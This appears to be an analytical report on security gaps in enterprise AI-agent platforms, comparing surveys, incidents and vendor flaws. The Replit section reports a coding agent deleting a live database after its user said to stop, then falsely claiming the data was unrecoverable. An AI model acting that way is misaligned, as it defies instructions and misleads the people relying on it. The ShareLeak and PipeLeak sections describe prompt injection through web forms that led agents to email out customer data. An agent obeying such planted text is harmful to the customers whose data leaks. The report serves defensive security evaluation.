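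The available answers could explain much of the difference. In the survey covered by SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, 54.5% of organisations required a unique identity for each agent and enforced the rule. Another 32.2% had the rule but didn't enforce it consistently. A company whose agents shared a key despite the rule could truthfully pick the second answer, so shared credentials might exist at up to 35% of the organisations instead of 3%.

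Okta's 21% may also be too low. Another 20% of its respondents left agents to whichever team deployed them, and some of those teams surely share keys. If each respondent picked one answer, these two groups alone could bring the true share as high as 41%, which would put the surveys much closer together than they first appear. Shared credentials therefore seem to be common, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as 45.6% of companies.

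Excessive permissions are harder to measure because few respondents will have compared what their agents are allowed to do with what the agents need to do. Illumio asked companies for their two main controls for AI, and only 25% chose explicitly defining an agent's permitted actions. Some of the other 75% may also define them, since a company with a strict allow-list might have named human oversight and outside containment as its two main controls.

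### Why incident rates run from 65% to 95%

The headline figures on harm are all high, but they count different events. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 600 CISOs by the security company Trellix. ServiceNow's figures on UK firms appear in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026), and a survey by the research firm EMA appears in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026).

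| Survey | What counted | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Trellix | Insider risk from AI agents | 95% |
| ServiceNow, UK only | An "agentic security incident" | 88% |
| Illumio | An AI-related security issue or warning sign | 76% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | An AI agent security incident | 65% |
| EMA | An agent acting beyond its intended scope | 65% |

An agent can act out of scope without causing harm, for example by looking up a second order when the ticket concerned only one. Risks and warning signs are broader categories, which also include cases where no agent acted out of scope.

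Illumio's breakdown shows how much the definition matters. The most common problem, reported by 35% of organisations, was AI making a recommendation that would have created a security risk "if followed". That could be bad advice from a chatbot that an employee ignored. At least 41% of organisations had some other kind of problem, and in 24% AI had accessed data it shouldn't have. The same survey could therefore support a headline of 76% if every problem counts, or 24% if only improper data access does.

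The Cloud Security Alliance says that every organisation with an incident reported real business impact, most often data exposure. Hundreds of ordinary security incidents would probably include some false alarms or near misses, so the survey question may have defined an incident as something with an impact, or the answer options may not have allowed for an incident without one.

The definition of an agent varies as well. The Alliance's questions on visibility and discovery included automated workflows, so a fixed script might count as an agent. Some of Illumio's questions were about AI in general.

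Company size can affect the rate even if everyone uses the same definitions. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, independently of the others. A company with n agents then has this chance of at least one:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each agent independently has a 1% chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident is 2% for the retailer's two known agents and 63% for a company with 100 agents. A survey of large companies could therefore show that most had an incident even though 99% of their agents caused none. Without the number of agents, a reviewer can't work out the risk from one agent from such a percentage.

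Self-selection probably raises the figures. A security manager who has just dealt with a misbehaving agent has more reason to answer a survey about agents than one whose company barely uses them. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* surveyed 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers, and deliberately included only workers who had used AI in the previous three months. The workers' answers can therefore describe how AI users behave, but not how many employees use AI.

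Other biases lower the figures. A company that can't see what its agents are doing won't notice most of their mistakes, so it may report fewer incidents than a company with good monitoring. A CISO who worries about personal liability might also describe a breach as a warning sign, or not mention it.

Sponsors also have a commercial interest in the findings. Okta concludes that identity systems are both the problem and the solution, and recommends its own product for agents. Illumio recommends strict limits on what agents can access, which its software enforces. *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* (Simmons, 2026) presents the EMA research as news from Cequence, another security vendor. Vendors keep publishing such reports. *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026) covered another in November, about agents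 on cloud platforms.

The sponsors' commercial interest is more likely to affect which questions they ask and which answer becomes the headline than to make them invent numbers. Illumio also reported that only 27% of respondents said advanced AI had made network segmentation, Illumio's main business, more important. A result like this, which hardly helps the sponsor's sales, deserves a little more trust.

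### Demonstrations, mistakes and attacks

Reports of actual incidents can show what harm the gaps have done, provided the reviewer separates three kinds of case. One kind is a demonstration, in which a researcher shows that an attack is possible, usually on a test system. BodySnatcher and the findings on Vertex AI and AgentCore are demonstrations. They are good evidence of a design fault but give little indication of how often criminals exploit it.

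An agent can cause damage by mistake, without an attacker, when it has permission to do something harmful and does it while trying to complete its task. In a criminal attack, someone sets out to steal or destroy, and an agent or its credentials may be only one step in the attack.

For the last two kinds, a useful test is whether ordinary software with the same access would have failed in the same way. If so, the company needs better access control, whether or not it uses agents. If not, the failure depended on something about the agent itself.

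Lists of agent incidents often mix failures specific to agents with general software security failures. For example, Claw Times, drawing on VentureBeat, describes a breach at the AI startup Mercor as a failure to enforce and isolate. The breach came through LiteLLM, a software library for calling language models. A compromised version of the library could harm any program that installed it, so the breach is weak evidence about agents.

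### The deleted Replit database

In a well-known incident in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to.

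The gap was excessive permission. The agent needed to edit code and perhaps change a test database, but it could also destroy live data. Lemkin's instruction to stop was only text in the model's input, and nothing outside the model enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

A person or ordinary software with the same access could have done the same damage. In 2017, an engineer at GitLab wiped much of the company's live database by running a command on the wrong server. But a script deletes a database only if someone writes a command to do that and then runs the script. At Replit, the agent produced the command itself after its user had told it to stop. Limiting access would have prevented the damage from either a script or an agent, but reading the code beforehand would have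 helped only with a script.

The agent's false statement that the data couldn't be recovered was also a problem that a script wouldn't have caused. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could restore.

Lemkin's project was a one-person trial, and its data was recoverable. The case shows how such a mistake happens, but not how often companies with proper backups and separate test systems suffer one.

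### Stolen tokens from a sales chatbot

The theft of Drift's OAuth tokens in August 2025 had much wider effects. Drift is a chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft, and many customers had connected it to Salesforce. Attackers used the tokens for those connections to export customer records. Google's threat researchers said the campaign may have affected more than 700 organisations. The victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks.

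Salesloft's investigation found that the attackers had entered its GitHub account months earlier and later taken the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. Salesforce then answered their requests, which carried valid tokens, so the attackers didn't need to trick the chatbot's model.

Two gaps contributed. The tokens worked for anyone who held them, and many allowed far more access than was needed to answer a sales question. Okta, which also used Drift, said the attackers tried one of its tokens but failed because its Salesforce system accepted the token only from approved IP addresses.

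If the chatbot had been an ordinary program that copied contact details every night, the stolen token would have given the attackers the same records. The incident is a reason to use narrow permissions and tokens that a thief can't reuse, but it isn't evidence that language models are easy to manipulate.

### The Binance theft

The most expensive case is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's incident report:

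1. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his work and his colleagues.
2. In September, someone offered another engineer a job at an invented company. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
3. On October 20, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
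4. On October 29, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets.

The hackers took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, then moved on to other currencies. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), they were still removing funds nearly four hours after the first theft, as Binance tried to lock down its systems. By November 3, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

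Binance's first account, the October 30 *Security Incident Update*, was much shorter. It mentioned an engineer's compromised laptop, access to a service container and unauthorised withdrawals, but not an AI tool. A reviewer who had classified the incident from that statement alone would have left AI out.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, said that the AI tool was the only new part of the hack. He described the other steps, including credential reuse and "an over-broad deployment permission", as familiar methods and said that "none of it required a model". Cybore sells a product for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, but this assessment does little to promote it.

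According to Segal, one of the gaps was excessive permission. Another was probably weak proof of identity, because the signing service accepted a script that used stolen credentials. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. That removes the attackers' access, but on its own it wouldn't narrow the permissions of whoever holds the new credentials.

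Ordinary software would have failed in the same way at the last step, since the attackers used a script and stolen credentials for the theft itself. The step on October 20 is harder to judge because the public accounts don't explain how the attackers used the AI tool. If the tool could run commands on colleagues' machines under its own authority, an ordinary remote administration tool with that authority would have been just as useful to them. If they persuaded the tool's model to do something its builders had tried to forbid, then it mattered that the tool was an AI agent.

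This uncertainty matters because companies will cite the case in arguments about agents. Attackers used an internal AI tool during a $6.3 billion theft, but the evidence falls well short of showing that an AI agent caused it. The accounts also don't establish whether the tool ran on an enterprise agent platform.

### Which figures can serve as a benchmark

A published figure is useful as a benchmark if the retailer can measure the same thing about itself and knows whom it is comparing itself with. By that standard, most headline figures fail:

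| Published figure | Use as a benchmark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 26% can revoke an agent's access within minutes (Okta) | Yes, as a rough guide | The retailer can time its own revocation drill |
| 34.2% check authorization when an agent attempts an action (SecureWorld) | Yes, once the reviewer has the sample details | The reviewer can verify this in the platform's settings |
| 49% can audit every agent action (Illumio) | With caution | Respondents may not have tested their logs |
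| 47% know where their agents are (Okta) | Only for confidence | Feeling sure doesn't make a register complete |
| 65% to 95% had an incident or risk | No | The definitions and the numbers of agents differ |
| 88% had "confirmed or suspected" incidents (AGAT Software) | No | The post doesn't name the survey |

Okta's figure on revocation is the most useful for the retailer. If the retailer's drill takes three hours, the reviewer can say that a quarter of the surveyed companies claim to complete revocation in minutes. The executives surveyed may have been estimating, so the retailer's measured time is better evidence than their claims.

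Counts from security products and internet scans are no substitute, because they cover only a vendor's customers or servers that anyone can reach.

The retailer's own earlier results are usually the best comparison. Each quarter, it can record how many unknown agents it found, what share of each agent's permissions was excess, how many sampled actions it could trace, and how long revocation took. The definitions should stay the same, and each record should note where the reviewer searched. If the number of unknown agents jumps from 2 to 15 after the first scan of employees' laptops, the retailer has probably found agents that were already there.

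## Why different platforms have the same gaps

The retailer's own quarterly figures won't show whether another vendor's platform would have fewer gaps. The published evidence suggests that it would mostly have the same ones:

| Platform | Unregistered agents | Unclear identity | Excessive permissions | Unsafe handovers | Inadequate logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Copilot Studio) | Documented | Partly fixed | Documented | Disputed | Partly fixed |
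| Google (Vertex AI) | Not assessed | Documented | Disputed | Not assessed | Documented |
| Amazon (AgentCore) | Partly fixed | Documented | Partly fixed | Partly fixed | Documented |
| ServiceNow (AI agents) | Not assessed | Fixed | Fixed | Disputed | Documented |
| Salesforce (Agentforce) | No evidence found | No evidence found | Disputed | No evidence found | Documented |

"Documented" means that researchers or the vendor's documentation has described the gap. "Disputed" means that the vendor calls the behaviour intended or attributes it to the customer's configuration. "Fixed" applies only to the reported case, so a similar weakness may remain elsewhere in the product. A platform may still have the gap if its cell is marked "no evidence found" or "not assessed".

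Excessive permissions and inadequate logs appear at all five vendors, but the severity varies. ServiceNow's logging problems are mainly a 180-day limit and records scattered across several tables, which are much milder than Amazon's default of not recording tool calls. There is the least evidence on unregistered agents, probably because that gap depends more on what a company's staff do than on the platform.

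### One fault in two products

The closest match between two platforms is a pair of prompt injection flaws, ShareLeak in Copilot Studio and PipeLeak in Agentforce. Capsule Security, which sells runtime protection for agents, published both on April 15, 2026. Both attacks started with a form that a stranger could fill in. *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (CSO Online, 2026) reports that both agents treated text from the form as a trusted instruction.

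| | ShareLeak (Copilot Studio) | PipeLeak (Agentforce) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text came in | A SharePoint form | A form for sales leads |
| What started the agent | The form submission | An employee asking about the lead |
| What the agent could reveal | Customer data in connected lists | Other leads, in bulk |
| How the data left | Email | Email |
| Vendor's first response | A patch, with no action needed from customers | Advice to turn on human approval |
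| Public identifier | CVE-2026-21520, severity 7.5 out of 10 | None when Capsule published |

The platforms' existing protections didn't help much. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious in Capsule's tests, but the data still left. Software meant to stop confidential data from leaving the company didn't react, because the agent sent the email through an ordinary, permitted Outlook action. The article doesn't say that any data leaked after the patch, though its headline could suggest that. In Agentforce, Capsule didn't hit a limit on how many records the agent would send, and the employee who had asked about the lead saw no sign that data had left.

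Capsule found the Copilot Studio flaw on November 24, 2025, and Microsoft patched it on January 15, 52 days later. Microsoft published the official record, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on January 22. Capsule called it "highly unusual" for Microsoft to give a CVE number to a prompt injection flaw in a platform for building agents.

Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the data theft "configuration-specific", since customers could have required a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, replied, "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent." The change Salesforce then made was narrower than that. According to Claw Times, Salesforce said after VentureBeat's report that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had turned on human confirmation by default for emails that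 agents send. An employee who is already reading a lead can reasonably confirm one email, but the same rule would be much less practical for an agent that answers 600 tickets a day.

CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) lists both flaws as addressed, but similar ones came before and after them. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security found ForcedLeak, which also used Agentforce's lead forms. Salesforce responded by limiting the web addresses an agent could send data to and securing an expired domain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. PipeLeak got around the address limit by using email. In September 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported another set of weaknesses, called SalesBleed, that leaked data through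 DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

Something similar happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot, a different product from Copilot Studio. Microsoft patched a prompt injection flaw in it called EchoLeak in June 2025. On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways for an email to make Copilot leak data without the victim clicking anything.

Paz says an agent is exploitable when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The retailer's support agent meets all three conditions, as would almost any agent that answers customers. This partly explains why two products with such different designs had the same flaw, but not why the platforms also share gaps in registration, identity and logging.

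### Access systems built for people

One explanation is that all the vendors built on access standards meant for people. Otsuka and colleagues point out that OAuth assumes that a person is present to give consent and that one program connects to one service in a single step. SAML, an older standard for signing in to several services with one login, assumes a web browser session. An agent that starts by itself with no user present and calls several services in a row fits neither standard, so its developers tend to replay a user's token or use a fixed key with broad access.

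If this were the main cause, the gaps should mostly occur where no user is present or where agents pass work to one another. Some do occur there. For example, Copilot Studio made triggered agents use their maker's login, and no deployed standard passes a user's authority along a chain of several agents.

Sign-in standards don't explain BodySnatcher, because the shared secret and the reliance on email addresses would be just as wrong in a system used only by people. They also don't explain the gaps in the logs, since Amazon could record every tool call by default whichever standard its customers used.

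### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

An administrator who can't predict what an agent will be asked to do may give it access to everything it could conceivably need. If this explains excess permissions, they should be plausibly related to the agent's job, and an agent with a narrow, fixed job should have few of them.

In the Agentforce case, a salesperson may ask about any lead, so the agent has to be able to read them all. Tenable's travel agent similarly needed broad permission to edit bookings because customers may want to change almost any detail, but it didn't need to let them change the price.

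However, much of the documented excess access is unrelated to the agent's job. Google's default account and Amazon's starter roles were visibly too broad, even without knowing what tickets would arrive. Uncertainty about future tickets explains why the retailer's support agent can read every order, but its access to most of the 29 operations it doesn't need must have another cause.

### Defaults that make setup easy

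A vendor wants a new customer's agent to work on the first try, and an agent with too much access works more often than one with too little. Capsule also blames insecure defaults for its two findings. If defaults are the cause, a gap should shrink soon after the vendor changes the default, without any new technology.

Several vendors have made their defaults safer. Salesforce turned on confirmation for agents' emails within hours of the publicity. Copilot Studio began giving new agents their own identities automatically, and Amazon's newer sample role leaves out most of the access that the starter toolkit granted. All three vendors could have chosen the safer setting earlier. Microsoft's Connected Agents and ServiceNow's agent teams are also open by default, and both vendors said that this is how the products should work.

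This explanation covers more of the table than any other, with some exceptions. Copilot Studio requires sign-in by default, but the maker of Microsoft's help-desk agent turned it off. Microsoft fixed ShareLeak without customers changing anything, so it wasn't a settings problem. Vendors also have other reasons for some defaults, such as keeping personal data out of logs.

Vendors could easily count how many agents had a given gap before and after they changed the default. Those counts would be much better evidence than a list of changes.

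### Protocols that leave identity to others

All five vendors also support the same protocols for connecting agents. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow among the founding partners of the A2A project at the Linux Foundation, which now maintains the protocol. More than 150 organisations support A2A, and developers download MCP software over 110 million times a month. An omission in either protocol could therefore affect nearly every platform at once.

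According to Otsuka and colleagues, A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorization to other protocols, while MCP treats identity as outside its scope. This was a defensible choice, because 150 organisations would have found it harder to agree on a protocol that fixed every detail of identity. But each vendor or developer then has to supply the missing part, and some don't, so it is unsurprising that a large share of public MCP servers have no authentication.

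Weak protocols explain few of the cases so far. They would cause gaps mainly at the connections between products, but many of the documented cases happened inside a single product. ShareLeak used Microsoft's own links to SharePoint and Outlook, PipeLeak used a function built into Agentforce, and ServiceNow's agents recruited one another within ServiceNow. Researchers had also found most of these flaws before the A2A protocol reached version 1.0 in April 2026. Weak protocols may matter more in future, as companies connect more agents across platforms.

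### Responsibility divided between vendor and customer

The vendor controls the platform, and the customer decides who can access what. A weakness that involves both can last a long time if each expects the other to fix it. Weaknesses that the vendor can fix alone are likely to disappear more quickly.

The repair times mostly follow this pattern:

| Case | Who had to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
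| BodySnatcher | Mainly ServiceNow | Fixed in 7 days |
| ShareLeak | Microsoft | Fixed in 52 days |
| Amazon's starter roles | Customers who already had them | New warning; old roles remain |
| ServiceNow's agent teams | Customers | Documentation updated |
| Google's two service accounts | Customers | "Working as intended" |
| Copilot's missing audit entries | Microsoft | Still open a year after the first report |

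The last row contradicts the prediction, because only Microsoft could repair its own audit log. PipeLeak is a partial exception, because Salesforce first treated it as a matter for customers, then changed the product after the press covered it. Publicity may therefore affect how quickly a gap is fixed as much as the formal division of responsibility does.

Divided responsibility also can't explain where a gap came from, because someone must have built or allowed the weakness before anyone could argue about who should fix it. It is more useful for predicting which gaps will remain. VentureBeat warns that if vendors call these flaws configuration issues, security chiefs "carry the risk alone". The retailer can reduce that risk by asking each vendor, before signing, which settings it will correct for existing agents when it finds a default was unsafe.

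### A check from outside the large vendors

The five vendors share staff, customers and standards, so a platform with a different history makes a useful comparison. Agentverse, from Fetch.ai, hosts agents and lists them in a public registry. It uses a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Its own protocol for messages between agents is older than MCP and A2A. In early 2026, Agentverse had more than 36,000 registered agents.

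Dey and Viradecha examined the 204 endpoints in Agentverse's documentation, which are the addresses where programs request its functions. With a standard key, 29 worked fully, and another 15 needed further authentication or parameters. The two researchers counted 62 missing capabilities, but many of these, such as insurance for agents, have little to do with security. The ones that matter here match the five gaps fairly closely:

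| Gap | What Dey and Viradecha found on Agentverse |
|---|---|
| Unregistered agents | A public registry, but its search shows at most 10,000 results |
| Unclear identity | A separate cryptographic key pair for each agent, but no proof of which agent took an action |
| Excessive permissions | Access to every function for every agent, and secrets shared across the whole account |
| Unsafe handovers | No built-in method of delegation and no standard way to ask a person |
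| Inadequate logs | Only recent entries, with no permanent record of actions |

Agentverse is strongest on identity because each agent has its own key pair instead of using a person's login. But its agents still share secrets and have no individual limits on what they may do, so access systems built for people can't be the main cause of these gaps there. MCP and A2A can't be the main cause either, because the agents communicate through Agentverse's own protocol and need an adapter to use A2A.

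The registry also shows that listing agents is separate from controlling them. Anyone can register an agent without approval, which Dey and Viradecha consider a strength because it keeps the platform open, though a company's security team would see it as a weakness. A search for a common word such as "data" stops at 10,000 results, so nobody can use it to list every agent in a large category.

Fetch.ai's Agentverse has no way to give each agent its own permissions or secrets. Amazon has had mature tools for both for years, but its starter toolkit still created roles that covered a whole account. Customers of both platforms could therefore end up with agents that had too much access, although Amazon could fix this with tools it already had, while Fetch.ai would have to build them. This supports the explanation about easy setup, since Amazon's default was unsafe even though the controls were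 available.

The Agentverse audit is a weaker check than it may seem. Dey and Viradecha found the gaps partly by comparing Agentverse with what large cloud providers already sell, so they were almost certain to find missing cloud features. They also say that some gaps may not apply to platforms with other designs. Agentverse is young and unfinished, and a platform with few controls will match almost any list of missing ones. The audit makes it less likely that the gaps come only from the large vendors' shared standards, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

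### An old access problem or a new one

Security specialists disagree about whether any of this is new. Some think agents inherit a problem companies have had for decades. Hardy's compiler had too much authority in the 1970s, and Ori Segal found familiar methods behind nearly every step of the Binance theft. Companies were already struggling to manage software accounts. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million such identities, which outnumbered people by 144 to 1. A company that never worked out what its old scripts could access will probably do no better with agents.

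Otsuka and colleagues, however, consider the gaps structural and argue that more engineering alone won't close them, because an agent's behaviour varies even when its model and input stay the same. Gekker and colleagues are more cautious, writing that traditional security measures "may no longer suffice" for agents. Carter Rees of the company Reputation also told VentureBeat that defences based on fixed rules are not enough for agents, but his reason is prompt injection.

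This argument confuses the randomness of a model's output with its vulnerability to prompt injection. Removing the randomness wouldn't prevent ShareLeak, because the model would still receive instructions and data mixed together, which makes prompt injection possible. If a model always gave the same answer to the same input, a stranger's comment that worked once would work every time that input was repeated.

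Ordinary software had a version of that problem too. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and poorly written programs ran them. Programmers now reliably prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equally reliable separation, although designs such as CaMeL try to build one around the model. The structural view is therefore right on an important point, but the problem may not be permanent.

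Both sides would tell the retailer to register its agents, narrow their permissions and keep better logs. They differ about what to do after that:

| Situation | If the problem is inherited | If it is structural |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has only the permissions its task needs | Approve it and review it on schedule | Also keep private data, strangers' text and outgoing messages apart |
| The vendor patches an injection flaw | Confirm the patch and close the case | Expect another route and keep extra limits in place |
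| The vendor replaces the model | Check that the permissions are unchanged | Repeat the security tests, because the behaviour may have changed |
| There is money for one more control | Spend it on managing accounts and access | Spend it on checking each action before it happens |

The inherited view works surprisingly well for the customer with the cracked kettle. If the agent uses her delegated token and its email tool can only send to the address on the order, text planted in her ticket can at most make the agent send her own data back to her.

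In the Agentforce case, limiting the agent to the employee's permissions would not have protected the other leads, because she was entitled to read all of them. The administrator in AppOmni's ServiceNow test also had broad access. Least privilege still leaves a lot of data exposed when a stranger writes the text the agent reads and the person who starts the agent has broad access. Here the retailer needs the structural remedies. It could have one agent summarise leads without being able to send anything, and require an employee to write or confirm any email to an outsider.

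VentureBeat advises letting Copilot Studio agents email only addresses inside the company. That would have blocked the route ShareLeak used to send data out. The restriction suits an agent that prepares reports for staff, but it would make a customer support agent useless. The retailer can therefore use this simple restriction for some of its agents, but has to put more work into securing the few that both read strangers' text and write back to strangers.

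Supporters of the structural view also disagree about how to check actions. Capsule uses small language models to judge each tool call before it runs. Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, argues that "intent analysis cannot always work" and that security products should watch what agents actually do. Both companies sell the kind of product they recommend. Otsuka and colleagues describe a third approach, the Multi-Agent Policy Language (MAPL). A company uses it to specify which tools an agent may use, in what order and under what conditions, and software at the tool blocks any call that breaks those rules. MAPL borrows from both views, since it uses fixed rules but assumes that the model will sometimes propose something harmful. It is probably the best place for the retailer to start, because a fixed rule applies the same way however an attacker words the ticket.

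More of the documented cases fit the inherited view than the structural one. Correct permissions or proper identity checks would have prevented most of the harm in BodySnatcher, the Google and Amazon findings, and the Drift theft. The repeated leaks from Agentforce and Microsoft 365 Copilot are the best evidence for the structural view, although a product can also have repeated flaws simply because many people are attacking it.

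### How much similarity researchers would find anyway

The platforms may also look more alike than they are, because a few companies produced most of the evidence and tended to look for the same faults on each platform. Capsule found both flaws in its matched pair. Unit 42 studied the default permissions of both Google's and Amazon's agents, and AppOmni reported both of the main ServiceNow cases. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes how Zenity presented one family of attacks against six products, including Copilot Studio, Salesforce Einstein and Google Gemini. The attacks all relied on instructions hidden in harmless-looking material.

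Suppose two platforms each have 20 kinds of fault, and only 3 are common to both. Together they have 37 kinds of fault, of which about 8% are shared. If researchers test only for those 3, everything they find on one platform will also turn up on the other, and the platforms will seem to have identical weaknesses.

Researchers also have reasons to publish successes and leave out failures. A company that tries an attack on five platforms and succeeds on two will probably write about the two. Capsule timed the announcement of its $7 million in funding to coincide with its disclosure, which shows the commercial value of a striking result, though the flaws are no less real. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of such reports because so many are overhyped, but describes one from Zenity as sobering. Zenity tested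 a replica of a well-known Copilot Studio agent, so the result shows what the design allowed, though not necessarily what the original agent would have done.

The bias affects some columns of the table more than others. The evidence on logs comes largely from the vendors' own documentation, and a vendor has no reason to exaggerate what its product fails to record. Anyone can also ask all five vendors the same question, such as whether the platform records tool calls by default, and compare the answers. Poor logging is therefore the best supported of the five shared weaknesses. The evidence on handovers depends much more on which products researchers happened to try.

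Researchers' choice of what to test can also hide similarities between platforms. Finding an unregistered agent makes a less striking demonstration than stealing a customer database, so researchers have less reason to look for one on Google's or ServiceNow's platform. A fairer comparison would run the same tests, chosen in advance, on all five platforms and publish the passes along with the failures. The retailer can do this on a small scale by giving each platform it already uses the same harmless test agent and recording what the agent can reach before anyone changes a setting.
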